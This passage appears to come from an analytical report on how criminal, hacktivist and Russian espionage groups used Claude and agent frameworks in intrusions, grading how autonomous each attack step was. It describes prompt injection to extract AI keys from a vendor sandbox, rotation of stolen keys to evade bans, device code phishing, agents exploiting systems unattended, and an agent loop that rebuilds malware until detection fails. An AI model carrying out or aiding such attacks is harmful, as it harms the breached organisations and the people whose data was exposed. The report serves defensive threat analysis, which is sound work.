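Anthropic's strongest statement about automation in the ShinyHunters cases concerns the first SaaS provider. When a customer's employees sign in to such a service with their work accounts, the service keeps their access tokens in a session store. Anyone who copies the store can pose as those employees until the tokens expire. The affiliate had already used its access to the provider to take data belonging to about 200 customers. It then copied the session store, which held more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's sign-in system, in about 34 hours. Anthropic follows this with a single sentence: "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

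The work could be copying the tokens, both thefts, or the entire breach from the first entry onwards. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also doesn't make clear which is meant, because it places the sentence directly after the token theft, which it presents as the end of the breach.

The narrow reading follows the text most closely, because the sentence before it describes the token theft. The numbers give some support to a wider one. Over 34 hours, 2,100 sets is about one a minute, but a database can normally return 2,100 records in seconds, so most of the 34 hours of "the work" probably went on something other than copying. The agents may have had to work out where the tokens were and how to read them, the tokens may have come in gradually as people signed in, or the 34 hours may include some of the theft from the 200 customers.

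Even so, the widest reading is hard to defend. Anthropic doesn't explain how the affiliate first got into the provider, and it is odd to credit agents with nearly all of a break-in without describing it. Anthropic also writes that "the operators" used the foothold to extract the customers' data. This may be loose wording, since the operators would be responsible for the theft even if agents carried it out, but it doesn't support the idea that the agents chose to take the data.

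The sentence is about who did the work, not who decided on it. A person might have decided in those 34 hours to attack this provider, take the customers' data, and go back for the tokens, and agents would still have done nearly all of the work. "Nearly" means that people did some of it, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they gave a few approvals or did the one difficult part that the agents couldn't manage.

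Claude's role was different at the second SaaS provider, where the attacker got in through a flaw in the provider's website and gained higher privileges. Anthropic says Claude helped the attacker identify, understand and use the provider's programming interfaces, which let other software communicate with the service. Claude also helped create privileged tokens and build tools for exporting data in bulk across many tenants. Claude may have run some commands itself, but the attacker appears to have moved the operation from one step to the next, so "human-directed" is the safer grade.

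The second theft nevertheless affected many more organisations, with thousands of customers compared with about 200 in the first. This is probably because all the customers of a SaaS provider use the same software, with their data laid out in much the same way, so a tool that can export one customer's records can usually export everyone's. Once Claude had helped build the tool, an ordinary program could repeat the export for each customer. The number of victims therefore depends at least as much on how many customers the provider had as on how independently the AI worked.

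The same point applies to the first theft. If agents write a script and run it 200 times, they have done the work in one sense, but most of the decisions went into the first version. Anthropic doesn't separate the time agents spent working things out from the time their scripts were running.

It isn't clear whether the same affiliate carried out both thefts. The Hacker News attributes both to one affiliate who specialised in attacks on SaaS companies. Anthropic describes the second as "a different compromise" by "the actor", which could mean the same affiliate or another. If it was the same one, they left one theft almost entirely to agents and used Claude as an assistant in the other. That would not be surprising, since people who use coding agents at work also vary how much they delegate, depending on how well they know the job and how serious a mistake would be.

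### General goals and unfamiliar systems

Anthropic's clearest account of how the affiliates divided decisions with Claude covers the intrusions in general. Anthropic writes that they often resembled "vibe hacking". Operators set general goals, such as using a credential that belongs to a particular organisation or retrieving data from a wide set of targets. Claude worked out the rest and gave the operators summaries of the results.

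A model pursuing such a goal can adapt to what it finds, whereas the app search was a script and could handle only what its author had anticipated. The airline, the energy company and the technology provider presumably had different databases, naming schemes and security flaws. Finding the customer records meant examining each system, guessing where they were, and trying again if the guess was wrong. A human intruder can do that too, but slowly, so odd or badly documented systems used to give companies a little protection, which Anthropic thinks they have now lost.

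The operators often seem not to have followed the details. According to Anthropic, they "may not directly understand each target environment" and left the specifics to the AI. frkoo's mistakes suggest that running a large operation doesn't require much care, either. The operator exposed the address of one of the servers and several Telegram bot access tokens, the same kind of mistake that the ten servers were searching for in other people's apps.

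An operator who doesn't understand a system can't usefully approve each action in it. If Claude proposes to read one table and not another, the operator has no grounds for objecting. The operator can still judge the result, because a file of credit card numbers is easy to recognise. So the operator still makes the first decision and checks the result, but loses control over most of the steps in between. The espionage group GTG-1002 worked differently in 2025, with people approving each major escalation.

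Those spies also had to check everything carefully, because Claude sometimes invented credentials that didn't work. Anthropic doesn't mention such errors in the ShinyHunters cases, but they may have occurred. Thieves who test every credential automatically can easily discard the false ones, and a criminal who wants any valuable data from any company can tolerate more mistakes than a spy who needs a particular document.

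Anthropic doesn't report how often the operator stepped in before the job was done, so it's unclear whether this counts as supervised or unattended. It describes GTG-50014 and the other most autonomous operations as having "minimal human input or supervision". It describes only the timed jobs of two espionage groups as having no human involvement. The evidence therefore doesn't support a more autonomous label than "supervised" here, though the supervision may have been very light.

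### Phone calls, extortion and resale

Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) lists phone calls to employees as one of ShinyHunters' two main ways into a company, along with attacks through software suppliers that the victim already trusts. The caller poses as the company's IT support and talks an employee into approving a malicious program's access to the company's data. Deceiving employees this way looks like the part of the operation that most needs a person.

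Anthropic includes phone deception among the affiliates' methods but doesn't say whether people or AI made the calls. Büyükkaya (2025), in *ShinyHunters Calling*, found that the group hired members of Scattered Spider, another criminal group, to make calls, and that it also misused commercial AI voice services that adapt to the victim's answers. The group's leader, however, said that Scattered Spider members made all the calls. It therefore isn't safe to assume that people made the calls, in the GTG-50014 cases or in others. Most of the affiliates' intrusions began with stolen credentials and needed no call.

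The evidence is better for extortion. After the terabyte theft, the operators put stolen material on a public website to press the victim to pay, and Anthropic lists making money among the decisions that attackers in general kept for themselves. Anthropic does not describe Claude setting a ransom or negotiating for these affiliates, as Claude had helped to do for GTG-2002 a year earlier. Extortion also gives criminals reasons to involve people, because someone who knows how frightened companies behave and how much they can pay may be more useful than another AI agent. Krebs reported that investigators suspect an executive at an American ransom-negotiation firm of helping ShinyHunters run a website that pressured victims. This is evidence about the wider group, and nothing connects that executive with GTG-50014.

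Attackers can also sell stolen data. Büyükkaya saw the group's leader offer airline data to possible customers in private messages, for up to $1 million per company. frkoo sold smaller items in larger numbers through an online shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's web address imitated the French national police, and the site included a map of the cardholders' addresses. Customers could reach it through Telegram.

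Here too, automation does not imply AI. Web shops have been able to take orders and deliver goods such as card numbers automatically since the 1990s. Claude's known role was in building the shop, which frkoo continued developing with an AI key stolen from a victim. The operator decided to sell and chose what to sell.

The attacker behind the second SaaS theft also claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws. The claimed payments were $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. Anthropic doesn't confirm the payments or say who wrote the reports to the companies. The $7,000 total is small next to ransom demands in the millions, but a bounty would carry no risk of arrest as long as the company didn't discover that the person reporting the flaw was also the thief.

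### The grades for the seven steps

Keeping access is the step with the least evidence about automation. The affiliates created new keys in victims' accounts, forged sessions and installed back doors so that changing a password would not shut them out. Anthropic lists these methods but does not say who chose them or carried them out. The grades for getting in, extending access and taking data rest mainly on Anthropic's general description of goal-setting, and they may not hold for every affiliate.

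| Step | Who decided | Who carried it out | Who checked | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People, from what the searches turned up | Mostly ordinary software | Not stated | Supervised |
| Reconnaissance | frkoo set up the app search | Ordinary software, with Claude's part unclear | Software tested the credentials | Not stated |
| Getting in | Operators set the goal | Claude in many cases, the attacker at the second SaaS provider | Not stated | Supervised, but human-directed at the second SaaS provider |
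| Extending access | Claude, within the operator's goal | Claude | Claude wrote summaries for the operator | Supervised |
| Taking data | Operators set the goal | Agents did nearly all of the token theft, and Claude assisted at the second SaaS provider | People reviewed results, by Anthropic's general account | Supervised, but human-directed at the second SaaS provider |
| Keeping access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
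| Using or selling the data | People | People, with an ordinary web shop for card records | Not stated | Human-directed |

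## Two operations that ran on stolen AI keys

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys in the systems of several victims, and took more than the one frkoo used to go on building the card shop. Stolen keys mattered even more in two other campaigns Anthropic describes. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal, attacked AI companies to get them, and GTG-50029, the French-speaking hacktivist, used them to run a campaign for a month. Anthropic names both as examples of the most autonomous operations it found, so their details help show what it means by "autonomous".

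### What a stolen key is good for

Companies that build products on Claude pay for the text the model reads and writes, and the bill for each request goes to the customer whose key came with it. Keys are often easy to copy because developers leave them exposed in phone apps and on GitHub, where frkoo looked for credentials, and also on websites and in containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

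Anthropic says a stolen AI key gives the thief three things, which it calls loot, compute and cover. The thief can sell the key, often through brokers who supply resellers of cheap AI access, and the resellers use up one stolen key after another. The thief can also use the key to run attacks at the owner's expense, and those attacks will appear in the provider's records as the owner's activity.

Stolen keys probably encourage automation mainly by making computing free. An unsupervised agent wastes a lot of work, because it follows dead ends, repeats failed attempts and may start a dozen subagents that all read the same files. Attackers who pay for this have a reason to watch the agent and stop it early, but those using someone else's key can let it run all night at no cost. Stolen keys also provide cover. An attacker whose own account is closed by Anthropic has to start again, but one with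 a stock of stolen keys can switch to the next.

The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. With it they broke into a French retail chain, probed a company that runs a digital identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, and frkoo used it for the card shop. Anthropic traces the stolen keys in these intrusions to software vendors that served the targets. That could explain why this key worked for so long, since its owner may not have been broken into and so had no intrusion to notice.

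The key worked for three weeks, but the agents may not have worked without a person for that long. The affiliates may have started every job themselves.

### PentAGI

A key gives an attacker access to the model but not the software that turns it into an agent. PentAGI, a free agent framework for penetration testing, supplies that software. In penetration testing, a company has professionals attack its own systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. The user gives PentAGI a target and a goal. Its agents then plan the test, run ordinary security tools, keep notes on the results and decide what to try next.

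A small company that can't afford a team of testers might legitimately run such a framework on its own systems every week. A test is legal only with the target's permission, but the software works just as well against a company that never gave it.

Several of the operations Anthropic disrupted ran on public frameworks or modified versions of them. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 both ran PentAGI itself or something similar.

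A public framework reduces the human work needed before a campaign starts. People had to design and build the system used in GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Frameworks like PentAGI were built by others for a different purpose, but Anthropic says they reproduce much of that system, so an attacker who downloads one skips most of that work.

### From hotel bookings to AI companies

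Before GTG-50020 took an interest in AI, it broke into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. It copied roughly 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid. It also doesn't describe what Claude did in this theft, which involves the only large sum of money in the case but has the least evidence of automation.

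Some of GTG-50020's other tools were largely automated but didn't need an AI agent. Bots opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, using paid services to solve the CAPTCHAs. Another tool sat between a victim and a real identity check, let the victim complete it, and kept the verified login for the attacker. Criminals were using both kinds of tool well before AI agents existed.

The attacks on the AI industry began with a vendor's automated testing environment, or sandbox. A sandbox is meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from anything valuable, but this one held working credentials. GTG-50020 inserted malicious instructions into it and extracted the credentials, including the vendor's keys for models from several AI providers.

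This looks like prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. A model that reads a document containing an order may carry out the order. Anthropic found that several other attackers had used prompt injection to extract keys from services that repackage AI models. If GTG-50020 did the same, the vendor's own AI automated part of the theft by handing over the keys. It is unknown whether the attacker or Claude wrote the malicious instructions.

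GTG-50020 then used the stolen keys to continue attacking the vendor while also attacking unrelated targets. Anthropic writes that the attackers "automatically switched" to a victim's keys once they had them. This could mean that software made the switch, in which case the operation could move to new keys and continue without anyone deciding that it should. It may only mean that the attackers always switched, since Anthropic introduces the remark with "in effect" and describes the attackers as doing the switching.

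The follow-on campaign against roughly thirty AI companies took about four days, or a little over three hours per company. GTG-50020 had found one method that worked and repeated it against each company with small changes. The pace alone doesn't show that the attacker was absent, because a determined person could keep it up with an agent doing the typing, more easily if several attacks ran at once.

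The small changes are better evidence that AI was useful. A script tends to fail when the next company's systems are set up differently, while an agent can adjust. Still, Anthropic does not say who made the adjustments, or how many of the thirty companies GTG-50020 got into. The Next Web repeated Anthropic's general statement that individual operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, but for this campaign "targets" would be a safer word than "victims".

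GTG-50020's goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. AI vendors and evaluators were sensible targets because some of them work with restricted models. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all of them failed, so its ability to repeat a working method thirty times did not help.

### GTG-50020's two ways of working

Anthropic describes two ways in which GTG-50020 used agents to break into systems. It labels one of them "human-directed" and the other "autonomous".

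In the human-directed version, the attacker kept a file for each target that set out what to attack. The file started a workflow that divided the job among reconnaissance and exploitation agents working in parallel. The workflow then tested their findings a second time to check that the access worked, added the ones that passed to a running report, and moved on to the next target.

The autonomous version used a public testing platform. Anthropic doesn't name the platform here, though the description would fit PentAGI. The attacker aimed the platform at a target's web applications, and its agents tried several common kinds of attack "without human supervision". They saved any weaknesses and credentials they found to the attacker's workspace.

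The attacker had also set this platform to find weaknesses in live systems and exploit them. A cautious tester asks the client before exploiting a weakness, and GTG-1002's attacks also stopped at that point for a person's approval. GTG-50020's pipeline had no such pause. Anthropic had considered that approval one of the four to six critical decisions in 2025, but here the attacker made it in advance through a setting.

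Otherwise, the two versions differ less than their labels suggest. In both, a person had to choose the target, and agents did the testing. "Human-directed" seems to describe how the attacker picked targets, and Anthropic mentions no approvals between the start of the workflow and the report. If the attacker had written ten target files in the evening, the agents might have worked through all ten by morning.

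Anthropic says that nobody supervised the agents in the pipeline, which is enough to grade it "unattended". For the other workflow, it doesn't explain whether a person or a program repeated the tests. A person repeating them could have corrected the agents at that point, so "supervised" is the safer grade for everything after the choice of target.

It is unclear how much the pipeline achieved. Anthropic doesn't link any particular break-in to it and describes its output as "potential findings and credentials". Agents that run unattended but never get into a website are weak evidence that a successful break-in no longer needs a person. It is also unclear which method GTG-50020 used against the thirty AI companies. Reusing a method that had worked once, with slight changes for each company, sounds at least as much like the workflow with a file for each target as like the pipeline.

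### One hacktivist and 42 targets

GTG-50029, a hacktivist, built a scanner that searched public containers for exposed AI keys and checked which ones worked. Other software rotated among the working keys so that the hacktivist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The keys gave access to Claude, which the hacktivist then used against political parties. CyberScoop's description of the hacktivist as targeting the parties "via stolen API keys" could be misread to mean that the keys opened the parties' own systems.

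Anthropic tracked 42 targets in the spring of 2026, including political parties, media, think tanks and the SaaS providers that serve them. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included databases of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data, and applications from students, some of them minors. Anthropic estimates the total at 12 to 26 gigabytes, a wide range that suggests the company had to reconstruct the amount from incomplete traces.

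If all 14 break-ins took place in the month that the campaign ran on stolen keys, the hacktivist got into a new organisation about every two days. That is fast for one person, but it leaves plenty of time to make a dozen decisions about each victim, so here, too, the speed is compatible with close supervision.

The division of labour was clearest in the theft from a platform for managing political campaigns. Its search function was open to outsiders, and Anthropic says the hacktivist gave agents the task of querying it repeatedly. They collected about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions. As with the ShinyHunters affiliates' bulk exports, we can infer little from the number of records about how independently the agents worked.

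The hacktivist added a script to a media outlet's website, and it automatically collected identifying details from thousands of readers' browsers. The hacktivist was mainly looking for editorial staff among those readers, in order to take over the staff's logins. The decision to target the staff seems to have been the hacktivist's.

The hacktivist put the material stolen in this campaign into a search site called "fafsearch", along with tens of millions of rows of other data, including national health identifiers and records from breaches of the justice system. The site was on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides who runs a site. Visitors could enter a name to find out whether that person had ties to the political movement the hacktivist opposed.

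Much of the data on the site therefore came from earlier breaches. The new harm came from combining it, since a leaked phone number becomes more dangerous when it is linked to a record of its owner's politics. Combining the data was also a large programming job, because the breached datasets used different formats for names, phone numbers and identity numbers, and the site had to match them. Anthropic considers this one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted programming used for a mass attack on privacy, and emphasises that one person built the whole platform. But millions of people use Claude for programming help, and such use is weak evidence that the break-ins ran unattended. Once the site was online, it could keep exposing people without further work by the hacktivist or an AI model.

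### Subagents and the WordPress flaw

The hacktivist used an agent framework to manage subagents with separate jobs. Some scouted targets before getting a login, some explored them afterward, some reviewed code, and some checked findings from different AI models.

GTG-50029 had subagents do at least part of the checking of findings, a change from 2025, when GTG-1002's operators had to validate Claude's results themselves. A second model can catch some of the first one's mistakes, particularly if the two tend to make different ones. Anthropic doesn't report how well this worked or whether the hacktivist also read the findings, so we can't conclude that no person checked them.

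The hacktivist's favourite way in was a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaw let an outsider create an administrator's account without a valid login, and the hacktivist used it to break into at least four victims' websites. If those belonged to four different organisations, the hacktivist must have got into about ten of the 14 by other means, most of which Anthropic doesn't describe.

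The hacktivist used Claude to write and debug the exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw, in one session. They also used Claude to build a test setup where they could try the exploit before using it on a real website. Anthropic's description is too short to show how much of the debugging was automated. The hacktivist may have read each error and asked Claude for another attempt, or Claude may have worked as a coding agent, going through many rounds alone with the test setup.

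It is also unclear who found the flaw. Some of the subagents reviewed code, so one of them may have noticed it, or the hacktivist may have already known about it and needed only a working exploit. If a subagent found it, the case would be much stronger evidence of what AI can do in an attack, because finding an undocumented flaw in such widely used software is usually harder than writing an exploit for it.

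Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and The Next Web headed this part of its story "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". The WordPress flaw is a partial exception. Security researchers knew its general type, but the flaw itself was not publicly documented, so website owners could not have looked it up and guarded against it. It may have been a zero-day in the strict sense, although the software's maker could have already known about it.

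Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into something like the well-funded groups that usually work for states. But it has published nothing that shows what this hacktivist could do without Claude. Someone who builds a key scanner, runs a team of subagents and recognises the value of an undocumented flaw may have been a good programmer to begin with. The hacktivist's skill affects how much of the work they could have done themselves, because a skilled person is better able than a beginner to step in when agents get stuck.

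Keeping access also involved reacting to events inside the victim's systems. On one website, the hacktivist found a weakness that allowed file uploads and built a back door on the spot to exploit it. They also installed a component that collected visitors' passwords, and put malicious code in the backups so that a victim who restored an old copy of the site would let them back in. Anthropic attributes all this to "the actor", but it also uses that term for work that AI carried out, so the wording doesn't show whether the hacktivist or an agent was reacting.

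### What the French press found

Anthropic doesn't name the victims, and public information about them comes mainly from French journalists. *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d'organisations* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the technology site Clubic, identifies the targets as about forty organisations linked to the French far right. One of the 14 that the hacktivist got into was a political party, which the article doesn't name. The search site's name also suggests far-right targets, since "faf" is French slang for a far-right activist.

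*Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d'extrême droite* (Paquette, 2026), published by the investigative outlet L'Informé, adds details that complicate Anthropic's account. The attacker's targets included members of a far-right party, members of a training institute, users of a discussion forum and subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. The attacker used Claude and at least one other AI model, a Chinese one, to collect and sort their data. This is very likely the same campaign that Anthropic described, because the methods and targets match.

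The second model would explain why the hacktivist's subagents were checking findings from different AI models. It also means Anthropic probably saw only part of the work, since it has no record of what someone does with another company's model. The part it didn't see might have been more or less automated than the rest.

Paquette also attributes the attacks to one hacker "or one team", while Anthropic is confident that it was one person. This matters because one person who broke into 14 organisations, built a search engine and published the results in a few weeks must have left a great deal to the agents, while three people could have done much more of it by hand. Anthropic had access to the Claude sessions and presumably has reasons for its view, but it hasn't published them.

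*Fuites chez Frontières* (Rahmoune, 2026), published by Clubic on the same day as L'Informé's article, reported that security flaws at the magazine had put the data of tens of thousands of subscribers at risk. This supports the idea that *Frontières* was an easy target, but it doesn't prove that GTG-50029 took the data. Anyone who found the flaws could have exploited them, and the media outlet in Anthropic's report may be a different one.

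No European authority appears to have published findings on the campaign. Early in the year, France's national cybersecurity agency wrote that it knew of no AI-assisted attacks on French organisations, and that it had not itself identified an AI system able to carry out every stage of an attack autonomously (ANSSI, 2026). If Anthropic and the journalists are right, the first statement was out of date within months. The GTG-50029 case doesn't contradict the second, because a person was responsible for choosing the targets and publishing the data.

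### How autonomous the two operations were

Anthropic describes its most autonomous level partly as working for hours or days with minimal human input, but it gives no figure for how long the agents in either operation worked without a person.

The case for placing GTG-50020 at that level is stronger, because its pipeline searched for weaknesses and exploited them without supervision. But the evidence of automation covers only the middle of an attack, not the 26-gigabyte theft, and Anthropic labeled one of the attacker's two methods human-directed.

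The evidence that GTG-50029 ran with minimal human input is weaker. The subagents did a lot of the work, but in the details Anthropic gives, a person made many of the choices, such as which movement to attack, which search function to empty, whose logins to look for at a newspaper or website, and what to publish. "Minimal input" may accurately describe some of the hacktivist's sessions with Claude. For the whole campaign, that description rests on Anthropic's general statement, because the published details only support calling the work "supervised".

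| Step | GTG-50020 | GTG-50029 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Human-directed: the attacker set the targets in both ways of working | Human-directed: the hacktivist went after one political movement |
| Reconnaissance | Unattended in the pipeline, supervised in the other workflow | Supervised: subagents scouted and checked findings |
| Getting in | Unattended in the pipeline, with no confirmed break-in, and supervised in the other workflow | Supervised: the hacktivist developed the WordPress exploit with Claude |
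| Extending access | Not stated | Not stated, although subagents scouted after logging in |
| Taking data | Unattended for credentials the pipeline collected, not stated for the 26 gigabytes | Human-directed for the 140,000 records, not stated for the rest |
| Keeping access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Using or selling the data | Human-directed: the attacker sought money for the stolen data | Human-directed: the hacktivist published the data and the search site |

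## Russian espionage against Ukraine and Europe

Unlike a thief or a hacktivist, a spy service usually knows whose mail it wants and aims to keep reading it for months without being noticed. GTG-20006 spied in this way on governments, armed forces and drone makers, and Anthropic found that it used AI at every stage of its operations. Human involvement varied widely. Anthropic cites the group as an example both of growing autonomy, because of how it rebuilt its malware, and of attacks in which a person picked every target.

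Anthropic's attribution relies on the work of others. The company writes that its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group also known as APT29 or Cozy Bear. It also writes that one of the operators, a Russian speaker who goes by "JackPoterz", uses methods and chooses targets typical of Russian state espionage. According to Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), the American and British governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a Reuters request for comment.

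The security firm ReliaQuest, which first disclosed part of the campaign in July 2026, thought the methods resembled those of a different group, APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. The Record's *Russian hackers hijack hotel Wi-Fi networks to spy on travelers, Microsoft says* notes the difference between this view and Microsoft's. Microsoft attributed the same activity to Storm-2945, which it considers a cluster within Midnight Blizzard, because the phishing, the method of copying email and the choice of victims resembled the group's earlier work. The SVR link is therefore a well-supported judgement, but the first two firms to study the attacks saw similarities to different Russian services.

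### What the group took

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations. They include ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with others in the Middle East and Asia. An organisation could be counted just for appearing in a plan, although CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The group also scanned email and remote-access systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone, so either the true total is well above 20 or Anthropic left out some that the group only scanned.

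The confirmed thefts are fewer, and many concern drones. The group exported the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers, targeted a military drone maker, and stole the vision-system software that it then spent several days reverse-engineering. Anthropic doesn't say which company the software came from. In a separate phishing campaign against diplomats and officials, the group copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body.

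The group's theft from a government technology authority in North Africa affected the most people, though it had no obvious connection with drones or Ukraine. The group used a stolen login to get in through the staff's remote-access gateway, then took over the central account server. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records and commercial registry data on more than half a million companies. Anthropic doesn't describe what Claude did in this break-in.

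The group linked its own browsers to victims' WhatsApp accounts, the way people do to read their messages on a laptop, and turned off read receipts so the owners wouldn't notice. It then exported conversations in Russian and Ukrainian. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group also found flaws in camera-streaming services that let it watch victims' live video.

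### How the group chose its targets

Anthropic says a human made "each individual targeting decision", as one would expect of a spy service. A spy service would break into a prosecutor's office for what the prosecutors know, even if many other offices had weaker passwords.

Claude helped with the preparation by working out which email and remote-access systems organisations used and by using public sources to build lists of people for phishing. Making such a list comes close to choosing victims. Anthropic doesn't say whether a person checked the names before the emails went out.

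The hotel attacks are harder to reconcile with a person choosing each target. The group used administrators' stolen logins at at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It changed the companies' DNS records, which tell a device which server to contact for a web address, so that guests' devices connected to the group's servers. The group then used fake error messages and update pages to try to persuade people to install malware on their computers and phones.

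These guests became targets by checking in, so nobody in the group had to choose them. The group then combined hotel records with data stolen from the guests' devices to find people worth pursuing, particularly Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. A person may well have chosen which Wi-Fi companies to break into and which guests to follow up, but software handled the steps in between for whoever connected. ReliaQuest found affected hotels in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, according to The Record, and believed corporate travellers were the main targets. Someone looking only at the hotels could easily have missed the group's interest in Ukraine.

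### Break-ins under a person's direction

Claude carried out parts of the intrusions itself, though Anthropic says it did so "under the actor's direction". It ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved from machine to machine. Few of the hackers Anthropic bans use AI for these tasks.

"Direction" could involve very different amounts of work for the operator. An operator might read the output of each command and order the next one, or might tell Claude to find the mail server in a ministry's network and return an hour later, after Claude had taken a hundred actions. Both count as human-directed, but in the second case Claude would choose nearly every action inside the network.

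Anthropic uses the word "portions" but doesn't say who carried out the rest, which also limits what we know. In the North African case, the attackers moved from the gateway to the account server and then to the database. At either point, a person could have taken over the keyboard, told Claude to continue, or been away. Anthropic writes that "they" did it, which would be correct in any of these situations.

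A spy service would have reason to supervise this part of the work more closely than a criminal would. If an AI agent's mistake alerts a retailer, the thief loses one victim among many, but a mistake that alerts a defence ministry could expose the whole operation and end access that took months to get. Closer supervision is only an inference, though, because Anthropic gives no examples of a person stopping or correcting Claude during a break-in.

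### Phishing that a person mainly adjusted

The group mainly gained access through device code phishing, which abuses a real sign-in method. Services like Microsoft 365 let people sign in on devices that are awkward to type on, such as televisions, by showing a short code that the user enters on a phone or computer. The spies start a sign-in themselves and persuade the victim to enter the code on the genuine Microsoft page, which signs the spies in to the victim's account.

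Midnight Blizzard has used this trick since August 2024, according to Microsoft. Anthropic says AI-driven workflows researched and registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for people who had been deceived. The person mainly stepped in to refine the workflows by editing Claude Code "skills", which are written instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task.

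This differs from directing a break-in. An operator who notices that too few recipients are responding can rewrite the instructions once to change every later email.

"Supervised" is a safer grade than "unattended", even though the emails may well have gone out while the operator slept. Anthropic writes only that the person "engaged primarily" to change the skills, so they may also have done other tasks, such as approving the recipients or reading a sensitive message before it went to an ambassador. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the skills needed changing, which matters because a workflow that runs for a month between edits is much closer to unattended than one that needs fixing every morning.

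### Jobs that ran on a timer

A successful phishing attack gives GTG-20006 access tokens that expire, and the group loses the account unless it renews them on time. It used scheduled jobs to renew the tokens and others to copy files from victims' cloud storage. Anthropic says that both ran "with no human involvement", which makes them the clearest unattended steps in the campaign.

The scheduled jobs are also among the simplest. Phone email apps renew their tokens without any AI, and backup programs have copied new files on a timer for decades. Anthropic mentions the jobs in its discussion of AI autonomy but doesn't explain whether Claude ran each time or only helped write a script. If it only helped write a script, the script carried out the thefts without a person or an AI model taking part.

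The difference matters little to the victim. An official who approved one false sign-in in March could still be losing new documents in June, even if nobody in the group had thought about that official since. A person must have decided at some point that the account was worth having, but after that the theft continued unless someone decided to stop it.

The group also used AI to automate the registration of its own devices as recognised devices in victims' organisations, which helped it keep its access. Anthropic says that AI "assist[ed]" here, a weaker claim than the one it makes about the scheduled jobs, and doesn't say whether a person started each registration.

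The group also had to go through what it copied, and it used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic doesn't say who decided what was important or who read the results.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that the spies used Claude to take the drone software apart. Anthropic itself says only that "they" did so, although it's hard to see how the company would know about the parts list and the unannounced product unless much of the work had gone through Claude. Several days is a long time for an agent working alone on one piece of software, so a person may have been asking questions and following up on the answers, or the job may simply have been difficult.

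### The malware loop

Security products recognise a lot of malware by the contents of the file. When a security firm finds a new malicious program, it writes a signature, a description that lets its product identify the file, and sends it to all its customers. The attacker then has to change the program enough to escape the signature, and has to do it again after the next discovery. Each change used to take a skilled developer's time.

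GTG-20006 gave the rewriting to agents. As Anthropic describes it, the process had three parts:

1. Agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware.
2. When a product did, agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and kept trying until nothing detected it.
3. The new version went onto temporary servers, ready for use against victims.

To use invented numbers, suppose an analyst needs a day to study a new program and write a signature, while a developer needs two weeks to rewrite the program. The defender has a large advantage, but it passes to the attacker if agents can do the rewriting overnight for $50. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

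Anthropic adds that capable attackers can now get past detections faster than defenders can produce them, "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how often the loop ran, how long a rebuild took or how long a new version went undetected. It writes that the agents "were designed to" continue until the malware was undetected, which describes their intended behaviour rather than a result. Reuters presented this as a result, describing a system that rewrote the code until it evaded detection again.

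Anthropic's argument also applies only to "static detections", which examine the file itself. Security software that monitors behaviour can still detect a program that reads all the passwords saved in a browser, however many times agents have rewritten its code. The loop can also respond only to detections the group knows about. If investigators recognise the malware but say nothing while they study the servers behind it, nothing prompts the agents to rewrite it.

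Some of the group's malware was meant to stop infected computers from receiving new signatures, a simpler protection that doesn't take AI. The loop would therefore have been most useful for reaching new victims.

The security firm ReversingLabs says it identified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. It reports receiving five builds of the group's stager, a small program that fetches the main malware, in 25 days. Each build had a different hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single character changes the hash, so the firm also used fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar two files are. Fuzzy hashing grouped the five builds into two variants of the code.

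This is the pattern the loop would produce, but ReversingLabs acknowledges that it can't tell from its data whether AI was responsible. A developer could produce one build every five days by hand, particularly if most of the changes were small. Ordinary software could do it too. Microsoft found that the group's control panel included a step-by-step tool for building new versions of its main implant, the program that stays on a victim's computer, with an option to scramble names inside the code. If the group had a similar tool for its stagers, a person could have made all five in a few minutes.

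The five builds are only the ones that reached ReversingLabs. The agents may have made many more and discarded them, or used them against people whose computers never sent a sample to anyone. ReversingLabs compared the code of the builds it received and recognised them as the same malware, though their new hashes would have evaded a defender who relied on a list of known ones. ReversingLabs sells that kind of analysis, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the point.

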